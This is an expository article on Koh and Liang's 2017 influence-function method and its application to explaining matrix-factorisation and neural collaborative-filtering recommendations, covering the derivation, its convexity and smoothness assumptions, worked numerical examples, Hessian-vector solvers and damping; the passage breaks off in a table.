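# Influence Functions for Explaining Recommendations: Koh and Liang's 2017 Method and Its Extension to Recommender Models

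## Recommendation models and the question of which data shaped a prediction

An influence function is a formula that estimates, without retraining, how a trained model's parameters or predictions would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find individual observations that strongly affect an analysis. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Interpretability into Latent Factor Models via Fast Influence Analysis*, applied it to recommender systems, which choose films or products for each customer. There it can identify the past ratings behind a recommendation. The estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the function that training minimises. Recommendation models often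 break those assumptions, so the explanations may be unreliable.

### Learning from a table of ratings

A recommender predicts how much a person will like things they have not yet tried. Some systems use descriptions of the items, such as a film's genre and cast. Collaborative filtering, the approach that matters here, uses only past behaviour. Its data form a table with one row per user and one column per item, and a rating wherever a user has rated an item. Most of the table is blank. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) report in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* that the training data for the contest Netflix announced in 2006 contained more than 100 million ratings, from about 500,000 customers on more than 17,000 films. A full table would hold around 8.5 billion ratings, so about 99% of the cells were empty. The recommender predicts the missing ratings and shows each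 user the items with the highest predicted scores.

Many services have no star ratings and use records of purchases or viewing instead. A cell then holds 1 if the user bought or watched the item and 0 otherwise. A 0 is ambiguous because the user may dislike the item or may never have heard of it.

The older way to fill a blank is to look at neighbours. In the item-based version, the system computes a similarity $s_{ij}$ between every pair of items, usually from how the same people rated or bought both. It then predicts user $u$'s rating of item $i$ as a weighted average of that user's own ratings of the most similar items $j$:

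$$\hat r_{ui} = \frac{\sum_j s_{ij}\, r_{uj}}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

Suppose a user gave 5 stars to a film with similarity 0.8 to the target and 2 stars to one with similarity 0.2. The predicted rating is the similarity-weighted average, 4.4, and the first film contributes 4.0 of it, so the arithmetic shows why the score is high. Amazon, which had more than 29 million customers at the time, used a related method. Linden, Smith and York (2003), in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, describe a page where customers could see why the site recommended an item. A user-based version averages the ratings of similar people instead. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, point out that this is harder to explain to customers, because people recognise their own past choices but do not know the strangers whose tastes supposedly match theirs.

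### Matrix factorisation and its neural successor

Matrix factorisation (MF) drops the neighbours. It gives each user $u$ a list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length $K$, typically somewhere between 20 and 200. Each list is an embedding; the literature also uses the term latent factors. The predicted rating is the inner product of the two:

$$\hat r_{ui} = p_u^\top q_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{uk}\, q_{ik}$$

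With $K = 2$, a user vector of (1.5, 0.5) and a film vector of (2, 3) give a predicted rating of $1.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 3 = 4.5$ stars. Working systems usually add a few constants, for example to adjust for a user who rates everything harshly.

Nobody chooses the embeddings by hand. Training finds them by making a single number small, the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the known ratings. For MF the usual loss is

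$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} \left(r_{ui} - p_u^\top q_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\|p_u\|^2 + \|q_i\|^2\right)$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large embeddings, with a constant $\lambda$ setting the strength, so that the model does not simply memorise the ratings it has. One popular training procedure goes through the ratings one at a time. For each it computes the error $e_{ui} = r_{ui} - p_u^\top q_i$ and nudges both embeddings by a small step $\gamma$:

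$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\, p_u - \lambda q_i), \qquad p_u \leftarrow p_u + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\, q_i - \lambda p_u)$$

These updates show why it is hard to say which data produced a prediction, because a rating's effect spreads through the whole table. When one user rates a film, the film's embedding changes. On the next pass, every other user who rated that film has a slightly different error, which slightly changes that user's embedding and therefore their predictions for films the first user never rated.

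In exchange, MF is more accurate than the neighbour method. Hu and colleagues tested both on viewing data from about 300,000 television set-top boxes, ranking all programmes for each user and checking the positions of those the user later watched. These programmes were on average 8.35% of the way down the list with the 200-dimension factor model, compared with 10.74% for the neighbour method.

Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) keeps the embeddings and replaces the inner product with a neural network. He, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, argued that the inner product is too rigid. They built a small example with four users in which no placement of the fourth user's embedding in a two-dimensional space reproduces the right order of similarities to the other three. More dimensions would fix this, at the risk of overfitting. Their network instead joins the two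 embeddings end to end and passes the result through $X$ layers:

$$z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} p_u \\ q_i \end{bmatrix}, \qquad z_l = a(W_l z_{l-1} + b_l) \ \text{ for } l = 1, \dots, X, \qquad \hat y_{ui} = \sigma(h^\top z_X)$$

Training fits the weights $W_l$, $b_l$ and $h$ along with the embeddings, and $\sigma$ maps the output to the range from 0 to 1. For $a$, the function applied inside each layer, He and colleagues chose the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. MF is a special case of the general framework that multiplies the embeddings entry by entry instead of joining them, then adds up the results with equal weights.

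He et al. reported significant gains over existing methods on two data sets, but *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) later found that a carefully configured inner product largely outperforms the network. It recommended the inner product unless the data set is large or the embeddings are very short. MF is therefore worth studying in its own right, not only as preparation for the neural case. Both models matter for influence functions, partly because they strain the method's assumptions in different ways.

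### Why these models count as black boxes

Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the embeddings, whose dimensions have no intuitive meaning. Training optimizes only the final prediction, and in MF many different sets of embeddings give the same predictions. For example, applying the same rotation to every user and item embedding changes the individual numbers but leaves every inner product the same, so there is no reason for any one dimension to stand for anything in particular.

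Embeddings can sometimes be interpreted, though. When Koren and colleagues plotted films by the two most important factors in the Netflix data, they found that one axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to mainstream formula. But they interpreted only two of many dimensions, and did so after the fact, using their knowledge of the films. Even a perfectly clear axis would not show which ratings determined a film's position on it.

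Hu and colleagues gave an early, partial answer to the question of which data shaped a prediction. If the item embeddings stay fixed, the best embedding for a user has a closed formula in terms of that user's past actions, and the predicted score splits into a sum with one term per action. For one viewer, their system recommended *Spider-Man* and traced it to cartoons such as *Batman* and *Superman*; the top five programmes accounted for 40% of the score. These explanations look sensible, but the size of a term is not the amount by which the score would fall if the viewer had never watched the programme. The viewer's own history helped to shape the item embeddings, which the formula treats as fixed. Each term also contains a weighting that depends on everything else the viewer watched, so deleting *Batman* would change the other terms as well.

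### Explaining by inputs and explaining by data

Before 2017, most methods for explaining black-box predictions treated the trained model as fixed. They altered the input, for instance by changing part of an image, and observed how the output changed, or they fitted a simpler model to approximate the original near a given input. Koh and Liang instead asked "where the model came from", meaning which training examples were responsible for a prediction through their effect on the model's parameters.

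For matrix factorization (MF) and basic neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which training data shaped a prediction is almost the only useful question. These models take only a user ID and an item ID as input, and neither ID has parts that could be examined separately. Changing the user ID gives a prediction for a different person. The model learned everything it holds about a user's taste from the training ratings.

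The direct way to measure how a rating shaped a prediction is leave-one-out retraining, which removes that rating from the training data, trains the model again on the rest, and compares the new prediction with the old. The influence of a rating is the predicted score with that rating in the training data minus the score without it, so a positive influence means the rating raised the prediction. In an illustration from Cheng and colleagues, a model predicts that User 1 will give Item B 4.6 stars. User 1's earlier 5-star rating of Item A has an influence of 0.30, so without it the prediction would have been 4.3. A favorable rating can also lower a prediction: a 4-star rating of Item C has an influence of −0.28, so without it the prediction would have been 4.88.

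Sorting ratings by influence gives what Cheng and colleagues define as a neighbour-style explanation. An item-based explanation lists the most influential of the user's own past ratings ("because you liked A"), while a user-based one lists the most influential ratings that other people gave the recommended item. Both resemble the explanations a neighbour-based recommender offers, but the ranking comes from the trained model rather than a separate table of similarities.

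Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that scoring all $n$ training examples this way takes $n$ retrainings. For the Netflix data, that is over 100 million. Restricting the search to the ratings that a neighbour-style explanation can mention would still leave about 6,000 retrainings to explain one typical prediction in both forms, because the average customer in that data set had rated about 200 films and the average film had nearly 6,000 ratings.

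### Slopes and curvature

To estimate the parameters that retraining would produce without actually retraining, a shortcut needs information about the loss near the trained parameters. A model with one parameter is enough to show what information is needed.

A model that predicts the same number $\theta$ for everything, trained on the three ratings 3, 4 and 5, has the loss $(3-\theta)^2 + (4-\theta)^2 + (5-\theta)^2$. The loss forms a U-shaped curve over $\theta$, with its lowest point at 4. The gradient is the slope of the curve, which is negative to the left of 4, positive to the right and zero at the bottom, where training stops. The Hessian is the curvature, or how sharply the curve bends. It is 6 here, and each rating contributes 2. With many parameters, the gradient becomes a vector of first derivatives and the Hessian becomes a matrix of second derivatives, with one entry for every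 pair of parameters.

Removing the 5 moves the bottom of the U to 3.5, so the influence of that rating is 0.5. Slope and curvature give the same figure. At the old minimum, the deleted rating contributed a slope of size 2 and the two remaining ratings contributed a curvature of 4, and 2 divided by 4 is 0.5. For a given slope, the minimum moves less when the curvature is greater.

The calculation was exact because the curve was a parabola. In general, the theory needs the loss to be strictly convex, meaning the curve always bends upward and has at most one lowest point. On a curve with two valleys, training may end in either one, depending on where it starts. Retraining without a rating might then land in the other valley, and the change in the prediction would have little to do with the rating. MF has this problem even with one user, one item and one-number embeddings. If the rating is 4,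 the pairs (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both fit perfectly, while the point halfway between them, (0, 0), misses by 4 stars. Koren and colleagues note that the MF loss is not convex because both factors are unknown, but that it becomes quadratic once either one is fixed.

Strict convexity is not enough, because the calculation divides by the curvature, which can still be zero at the minimum. For example, the curve $\theta^4$ has its only minimum at zero, where its curvature is also zero. The derivation therefore also assumes that the Hessian is invertible at the trained parameters, which is the many-parameter equivalent of nonzero curvature. The loss must also be smooth, meaning that its first and second derivatives exist wherever the calculation needs them. The ReLU in NCF is not smooth at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

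### Origins in robust statistics

The idea is much older than these models. Louis Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife, from 1972, makes a tiny change to an observation's weight instead of deleting the observation. Zhu and Cangelosi trace influence functions to Frank Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot badly distort.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, turned to deletion itself. Checking each of $n$ observations seems to require $n + 1$ regressions, one with all the data and one without each point. Cook used an identity that gets every answer from the first regression alone. If $X$ is the table of explanatory variables, $x_i$ the row for observation $i$ and $R_i$ its residual (the observed value minus the fitted one), then deleting observation $i$ changes the estimated coefficients $\hat\beta$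 by exactly

$$\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta = -\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i R_i}{1 - v_i}, \qquad v_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

The quantity $v_i$ is the observation's leverage, the share of the curvature along its own direction that the observation contributes. In the three-rating example, each rating has a leverage of 1/3 and the rating of 5 has a residual of 1, so the shift is −0.5, as before. As leverage approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, and deleting the observation can shift the fit by a large amount.

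Cook tried this on sixteen yearly observations of American employment, from 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 fitted worst relative to its expected error, but removing it hardly changed the results. The most influential year was 1951, which an analyst looking only for large residuals would have missed. A point can fit well because it pulls the fitted line towards itself. Cook and Sanford Weisberg later covered groups of observations as well as single ones in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980), using data from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida as an example.

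Cook had only sixteen observations, so he could have run all seventeen regressions. His formula saved him that work, and it was exact because the loss in linear regression is quadratic. Retraining a recommender without each of its 100 million ratings in turn is infeasible, and the recommender's loss is not quadratic, so any such shortcut has to be an approximation.

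## The influence function Koh and Liang proposed in 2017

Cook's formula gives the exact effect of a deletion, but it works only for linear regression. Koh and Liang wanted an estimate for any model that learns by minimising a loss. To get one, they calculated how fast the trained parameters change when an example's weight changes slightly, rather than how they change when the example is removed. This rate is a derivative that depends only on the slopes and curvatures of the loss at the parameters the model already has.

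Hampel (1974) had already studied the first derivative of an estimator in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*. Koh and Liang took the formula for influence on the parameters from Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), added an efficient way to compute it for large models, and tested it on models that break its assumptions.

### The derivation

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples. In a recommender, each one is a known rating together with its user and item. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on a single example, including its share of any penalty on large parameters. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average

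$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and call the new minimum $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) \right\}$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original model. With $\varepsilon = -1/n$, the extra term cancels $z$'s term in the average and leaves the loss on the other $n-1$ examples, so the minimizer is the leave-one-out model, with no approximation so far.

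The slope is zero at the new minimum:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

This equation contains gradients at $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$, which nobody knows without retraining. But for a small shift $\Delta = \hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$, the gradient at the new point is roughly the gradient at the old point plus the Hessian times $\Delta$. Writing $H$ for the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, the condition becomes

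$$\left[\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)\right] + \left[H + \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0$$

Two of the four terms drop out. $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$. The term $\varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\,\Delta$ is negligible for small $\varepsilon$, because $\Delta$ itself shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the product therefore shrinks like $\varepsilon^2$. Solving what remains for $\Delta$ and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence function for the parameters:

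$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This is slope divided by curvature again, with a matrix inverse in place of the division. To estimate the effect of removing $z$, set $\varepsilon = -1/n$:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The factor $1/n$ appears because $H$ is an average over the examples. The earlier three-rating example used a sum, so it had no such factor.

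The change in the parameters is seldom interesting in itself. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ changes by approximately

$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that the model does worse on the test example without $z$, so $z$ was helpful. To explain a recommendation, replace the test loss with the predicted score $\hat r_{ui}$. The influence of a rating is the score with it minus the score without it, which reverses the sign:

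$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on } \hat r_{ui} \approx -\frac{1}{n}\nabla \hat r_{ui}^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Koh and Liang also derive a version for altering an example instead of removing it, such as changing a rating from 5 stars to 3. This version replaces the example's gradient with the difference between the gradients of the altered and original examples.

### Where the assumptions enter

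The first assumption is that training reached a minimum, which is why the $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ term vanished. If training stops early, some gradient remains, and it would move the parameters even if the weight of $z$ did not change.

The expansion requires the training loss to be twice differentiable at the trained parameters, and the chain rule requires the test loss or predicted score to be differentiable there.

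Solving for $\Delta$ requires the Hessian $H$ to be invertible. Koh and Liang make the stronger assumption that $H$ is positive definite, meaning that the curvature is positive in every direction ($v^\top H v > 0$ for every nonzero $v$). They treat this as part of strict convexity, but strict convexity doesn't guarantee it. For example, $\theta^4$ is strictly convex, but its second derivative is zero at $\theta = 0$.

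The derivation is local to $\hat\theta$. A positive definite Hessian there is enough to describe how that minimum moves as $\varepsilon$ changes, even if the loss has other minima. Strict convexity rules out other minima, so retraining cannot end at a different one. Without it, the formula can give the correct derivative for the original minimum and still be wrong about the result of retraining.

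Finally, the derivative describes an infinitesimal change in weight, while deleting a training point changes its weight by $1/n$. The size of the resulting error depends on the data, and the error is easy to see with a very small data set. Koh and Liang call their derivation "not fully rigorous" and refer readers to statistics textbooks for a more careful one.

### An example with four numbers

Take the data 2, 4, 4 and 10, and a model that predicts a single number $\theta$ for everything, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$ on each data point $y$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta = 5$. The gradient for one point is $\theta - y$, which for the 10 is $5 - 10 = -5$. Each point has a second derivative of 1, so $H = 1$. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the fit by

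$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1^{-1} \times (-5) = -1.25$$

The mean of 2, 4 and 4 is 3.33, so the true change is −1.67. The formula finds only three quarters of it.

This loss satisfies every assumption, and it is simple enough to solve for any $\varepsilon$. Setting the slope to zero gives $(\theta - 5) + \varepsilon(\theta - 10) = 0$, and therefore

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon - 5 = \frac{5\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}$$

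Near zero this behaves like $5\varepsilon$, which is the influence function. At $\varepsilon = -1/4$ the numerator is −1.25, the figure from the formula, but the denominator is 0.75, the curvature that remains after the 10 is removed. The influence function divides by the full curvature of 1, including the quarter that the 10 supplied, because the derivation dropped the term $\varepsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta$. It therefore accounts for removing the point's gradient but not its curvature.

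The formula also underestimates the effect of removing the other points. Removing the 2 raises the mean by 1, but the formula predicts 0.75. Removing one of the 4s raises it by 0.33, but the formula predicts 0.25. All the estimates are too small by the same factor, so they rank the points correctly, which is encouraging for explanations that only list the most influential ratings. But the factor is the same only because each point contributes the same curvature. When some points contribute much more than others, the formula underestimates their influence most, and the ranking can be wrong. With a thousand numbers instead of four, each would contribute a thousandth of the curvature, and the error would be about 0.1%.

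Applying the chain rule to a curved test loss adds a further error. Suppose the test value is 3, so the test loss is $\tfrac12(5-3)^2 = 2$ and its gradient is 2. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the test loss by $2 \times (-1.25) = -2.5$, to −0.5, but half a square cannot be negative. The true loss after removal is 0.06. This second error does not arise for the predicted value, because the prediction here is just $\theta$.

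A Newton step corrects the first error. It starts from the trained parameters and jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss, here the loss without the removed point, so it uses only the curvature that is left. In the four-number example it gives exactly −1.67. For general losses some error remains because the curvature changes as the parameters move. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, point out that for logistic regression and similar models a single division turns the influence estimate for one example into the Newton step:

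$$\text{corrected change} = \frac{\text{influence estimate}}{1 - h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is a version of leverage. Each of the four numbers has $h_i = 1/4$, and $-1.25 / 0.75 = -1.67$.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared both estimates with retraining for logistic regression on images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect, while the corrected version, which adds up the corrected changes of the removed examples, stayed close to the retraining results. On film reviews with 512 features each, the ordinary influence function was accurate when there were far more reviews than features, and became less accurate as the number of reviews fell. Strong regularisation, meaning a heavy penalty on large parameters, also made it accurate, because the penalty then supplies most of the curvature.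 They also put mislabelled pictures of cars and trucks into a training set. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate the effect of removing one of these pictures, which matters because someone looking for the cause of a prediction wants to find single examples with large effects.

### High-loss examples and rare directions

Koh and Liang use logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, to show what the formula picks up. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 and $x$ is the list of features. The model gives label $y$ the probability $\sigma(y\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The derivative of the test loss with respect to the weight of a training example is then

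$$-\,y_{\text{test}}\, y \cdot \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}) \cdot \sigma(-y\theta^\top x) \cdot x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x$$

A negative value means that extra weight on the training example lowers the test loss.

The factor $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong label for the training example. The factor is 0.05 for an example whose right label gets a probability of 95%, and 0.95 for one whose right label gets 5%, so the second example has 19 times the influence of the first, other things being equal. Examples with high loss therefore have more influence, so a few outliers or mislabelled examples can dominate the parameters.

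The Hessian here is the average of $\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)\,\sigma(-\theta^\top x_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$ over the training examples. It measures how much the features vary, individually and together, with the most weight on examples whose predicted probabilities are near 0.5. Suppose one feature is present (with value 1) in half of the training examples and another in 1% of them, never both at once, and the model gives every example a probability of 0.5. The common feature's curvature is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ and the rare one's is $0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.0025$. Their inverses are 8 and 400. A slope of the same size therefore moves the rare feature's parameter 50 times as far, because fewer training examples contribute to its curvature. This move changes predictions only for test examples that have the rare feature.

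A common shortcut for finding training data relevant to a test example is to look up its nearest neighbours. If all the feature vectors have the same length, these are the examples with the largest inner product $x^\top x_{\text{test}}$, which leaves out both the training loss and the Hessian. Koh and Liang tested the effect of each omission on a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula treats every training 7 as helpful for recognising a test 7 and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the inner product of two images. Under the full formula, many of the 7s are harmful. Leaving out only the training loss greatly exaggerates the influence of many examples that should have almost none.

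It may seem odd that a correctly labelled 7 could make another 7 harder to recognise. Two features are enough to show how it happens. Let

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

and take a training example $x = (1, 2)$ and a test example $x_{\text{test}} = (1, 0)$, both with label 1. Their inner product is 1, so they look like neighbours that should support each other. But extra weight on the training example moves the parameters in the direction $H^{-1}x = (-1, 3)$. The second parameter goes up to fit the example better, and the first goes down to compensate, because the two features tend to occur together in the rest of the data and those examples' scores would otherwise change too much. The test example has only the first feature, so its score falls. The training example is harmful to it despite the shared label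 and the positive inner product.

### Computing the estimate without inverting the Hessian

With $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and each of the $n$ training examples contributes to them. Building it takes on the order of $np^2$ operations and inverting it takes about $p^3$, for a total of $O(np^2 + p^3)$. A matrix factorisation of the Netflix data with 50 numbers per embedding has about 25 million parameters, so its Hessian would have roughly 620 trillion entries. Most of them are zero, because two different users' embeddings never appear in the same term of the loss, but the inverse is generally dense, meaning that most of its entries are nonzero.

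Fortunately the formula needs only the product of $H^{-1}$ with a vector $v$, which is the solution $t$ of the equation $Ht = v$. Methods exist that solve such an equation using nothing but products of $H$ with vectors they choose along the way. A product of this kind is a Hessian-vector product, and one can compute it without ever writing down $H$, because it is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

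$$Hv = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\nabla R(\hat\theta + rv) - \nabla R(\hat\theta)}{r}$$

Subtracting the two gradients at a small $r$ loses precision, because the gradients are nearly identical and rounding errors are large compared with their difference. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, instead differentiated each step of the gradient computation with respect to $r$. The result is exact, takes about as much computation as another gradient, and needs storage proportional to $p$ instead of $p^2$. Modern software does this automatically. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient for three well-known neural networks with the JAX library, and four to five times as long for two of them with the PyTorch library.

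Conjugate gradients, the first of the two solvers Koh and Liang describe, turns the equation into a minimisation. The function

$$q(t) = \tfrac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$$

has slope $Ht - v$, so it is lowest where $Ht = v$. The method starts somewhere, moves along one direction to the lowest point on that line, and then picks a new direction in such a way that later moves do not spoil the earlier ones. For the two-feature $H$ above and $v = (1, 0)$, starting from $(0, 0)$, the first step reaches $(0.5, 0)$ and the second reaches $(1, -1)$, the exact answer. With $p$ parameters the method needs up to $p$ steps to finish, though far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step needs one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set, which takes $O(np)$ time.

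On large data sets even one pass per step is slow. Koh and Liang's second solver looks at a single training example per step. It comes from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, who designed it to speed up training. It begins with a series for the inverse that holds if $H$ is positive definite and no curvature exceeds 1:

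$$H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + \cdots$$

If $H$ is the single number 0.5, the running total is 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. Each total is 1 plus half of the previous one. The same recursion works for vectors, and the saving comes from replacing the full Hessian at each step with the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example $z_{s_j}$:

$$t_0 = v, \qquad t_j = v + \left(I - \nabla^2 L(z_{s_j}, \hat\theta)\right)t_{j-1}$$

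The random draws introduce noise but no bias, so the average result matches that of the full Hessian. Koh and Liang run the recursion several times and average the answers. If any curvature is greater than 1, they first scale the loss down, which does not move its minimum. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the recursion can also be seen as gradient descent, with a randomly sampled Hessian, on the same kind of quadratic that conjugate gradients minimises.

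The sum converges slowly when curvatures are small. If $H$ is 0.01, its inverse is 100, but the first 100 terms add up to only 63. In general, the speed depends on the condition number $\kappa$, roughly the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The analysis by Agarwal and colleagues requires about $2\kappa\ln(4\kappa)$ steps, which is 1,200 for $\kappa = 100$ and 212,000 for $\kappa = 10{,}000$. It also requires a number of repeats that grows with the square of $\kappa$, although one was often enough in their experiments.

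Both solvers, like the derivation, require positive curvature. If the curvature is negative in some direction, $q(t)$ decreases without bound along it, so it has no minimum. The series also diverges because its terms keep growing. With a curvature of −0.1, for example, each term is 1.1 times the one before. This is the practical reason for damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal.

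What remains is to score every training example, and a separate solve for each would be far too slow. But the vector that depends on the training example, $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$, appears only at the end of the formula. Since $H$ is symmetric, one can solve once for

$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$$

and then take the inner product of $s_{\text{test}}$ with each training gradient. In the two-feature example the solve gave $(1, -1)$. Its inner product with the training features $(1, 2)$ is −1, the harmful example from before, while for $(2, 1)$ it is +1, and no further solve is necessary. For a recommendation, the gradient of the predicted score replaces the gradient of the test loss. One solve then covers all the user's past ratings and everyone else's ratings of the same item, but the next recommendation requires a new one.

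With $r$ repeats of $t$ recursion steps, the full computation takes $O(np + rtp)$ operations. Koh and Liang's model for all ten handwritten digits was trained on 55,000 images and had 7,840 parameters, and they used 10 repeats of 5,000 steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 800 million operations, compared with 3.9 trillion for building and inverting the Hessian.

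## How well the formula predicted retraining in 2017

These savings matter only if the estimates agree with retraining. Koh and Liang first checked this on the ten-digit model, which satisfies the assumptions of the derivation. It is a logistic regression with one weight for each of 784 pixels in each of ten classes, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The loss included a penalty on large weights, which makes it strictly convex. Without the penalty, the Hessian would not be invertible, because some pixels near the edge are blank in every image, so the data don't constrain their weights.

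Koh and Liang picked a test image that the model got wrong and predicted how much removing each training image would change the model's loss on it. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects, one at a time, and measured the actual changes. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, both with conjugate gradients and with the faster stochastic solver. With 55,000 training images, treating the removal of one as an infinitesimal change loses little accuracy.

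### A loss with a kink

Their next model was convex but not smooth. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, here the 1s and the 7s, using a weight vector $w$. For an image $x$ with label $y$, equal to 1 or −1, let $s = y\,w^\top x$. The SVM uses the hinge loss:

$$\text{Hinge}(s) = \max(0,\, 1 - s)$$

The hinge loss is zero when $s$ is above 1 and rises linearly as $s$ falls below 1. Its second derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at $s = 1$, where it does not exist. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty of $0.005\|w\|^2$.

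Koh and Liang set the derivatives at the kink to zero and applied the formula, which considerably overestimated the effects of removing images. The data then contribute no curvature, so the Hessian contains only the penalty's curvature of 0.01 in every direction, and dividing by 0.01 gives large shifts. In real retraining, as $w$ moves after a removal, other images near the kink cross it and begin to counteract the movement. How far $w$ moves depends on how close those images are to the kink, but the formula misses this because the second derivative of the hinge loss is zero at any distance from it.

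The repair is to replace the hinge with a smooth curve that almost coincides with it:

$$\text{SmoothHinge}(s, t) = t \log\left(1 + \exp\left(\frac{1-s}{t}\right)\right)$$

The curve gets closer to the hinge as $t$ shrinks, and at $t = 0.001$ the two never differ by more than 0.0007. Unlike the hinge, the smooth curve has a second derivative everywhere. At this $t$ it is 250 at $s = 1$ but only about 0.05 at $s = 0.99$, so the Hessian now depends on which images lie near the kink.

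Koh and Liang kept the weights they had trained with the hinge loss and used the smooth version only to calculate influence. For a misclassified test image and its 100 most influential training images, they compared the estimates with the results of retraining on the hinge loss. The correlation was 0.95 with $t = 0.001$ and 0.91 with $t = 0.1$, and it fell further for larger $t$.

These figures are Pearson correlations, which equal 1 when the points lie exactly on any upward-sloping line, so they do not show whether the estimates are the right size. In the example with four numbers, every estimate was three quarters of the true change, but the correlation would still be exactly 1. A high correlation is good evidence for a ranking of training examples, but weaker evidence for a statement such as "without this rating the prediction would have been 4.3".

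Koh and Liang noted that ReLU has the same kind of kink, and suggested using smoothed components when calculating influence in ReLU networks. The SVM result makes this plausible, but the SVM's loss is convex, unlike a network's. None of their comparisons with retraining used a ReLU network.

### Damping

The only non-convex model Koh and Liang compared with retraining was a convolutional network, which recognises images by passing small filters over them. It used tanh, which is smooth, instead of the more common ReLU, which has a kink, so the smoothness assumption held. Two other assumptions did not. Training had not reached a minimum after 500,000 steps, because another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was also not positive definite, so neither of the two solvers was reliable.

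Koh and Liang's repair was to replace the loss near the trained parameters with a convex quadratic. If $\tilde\theta$ is the point where training stopped, the loss on each example becomes

$$\tilde L(z, \theta) = L(z, \tilde\theta) + \nabla L(z, \tilde\theta)^\top(\theta - \tilde\theta) + \tfrac12 (\theta - \tilde\theta)^\top (H + \lambda I)(\theta - \tilde\theta)$$

The quadratic's slope comes from the example, and its curvature is the curvature of the whole training loss plus a damping constant $\lambda$ in every direction. If $\lambda$ is larger than the size of the most negative curvature, the quadratic curves upward in all directions and $H + \lambda I$ has an inverse. The influence formula then uses $H + \lambda I$ in place of $H$.

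The effect of damping varies greatly with the curvature. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value Koh and Liang used for the network, the inverses change as follows:

| Curvature | Inverse without damping | Inverse with damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
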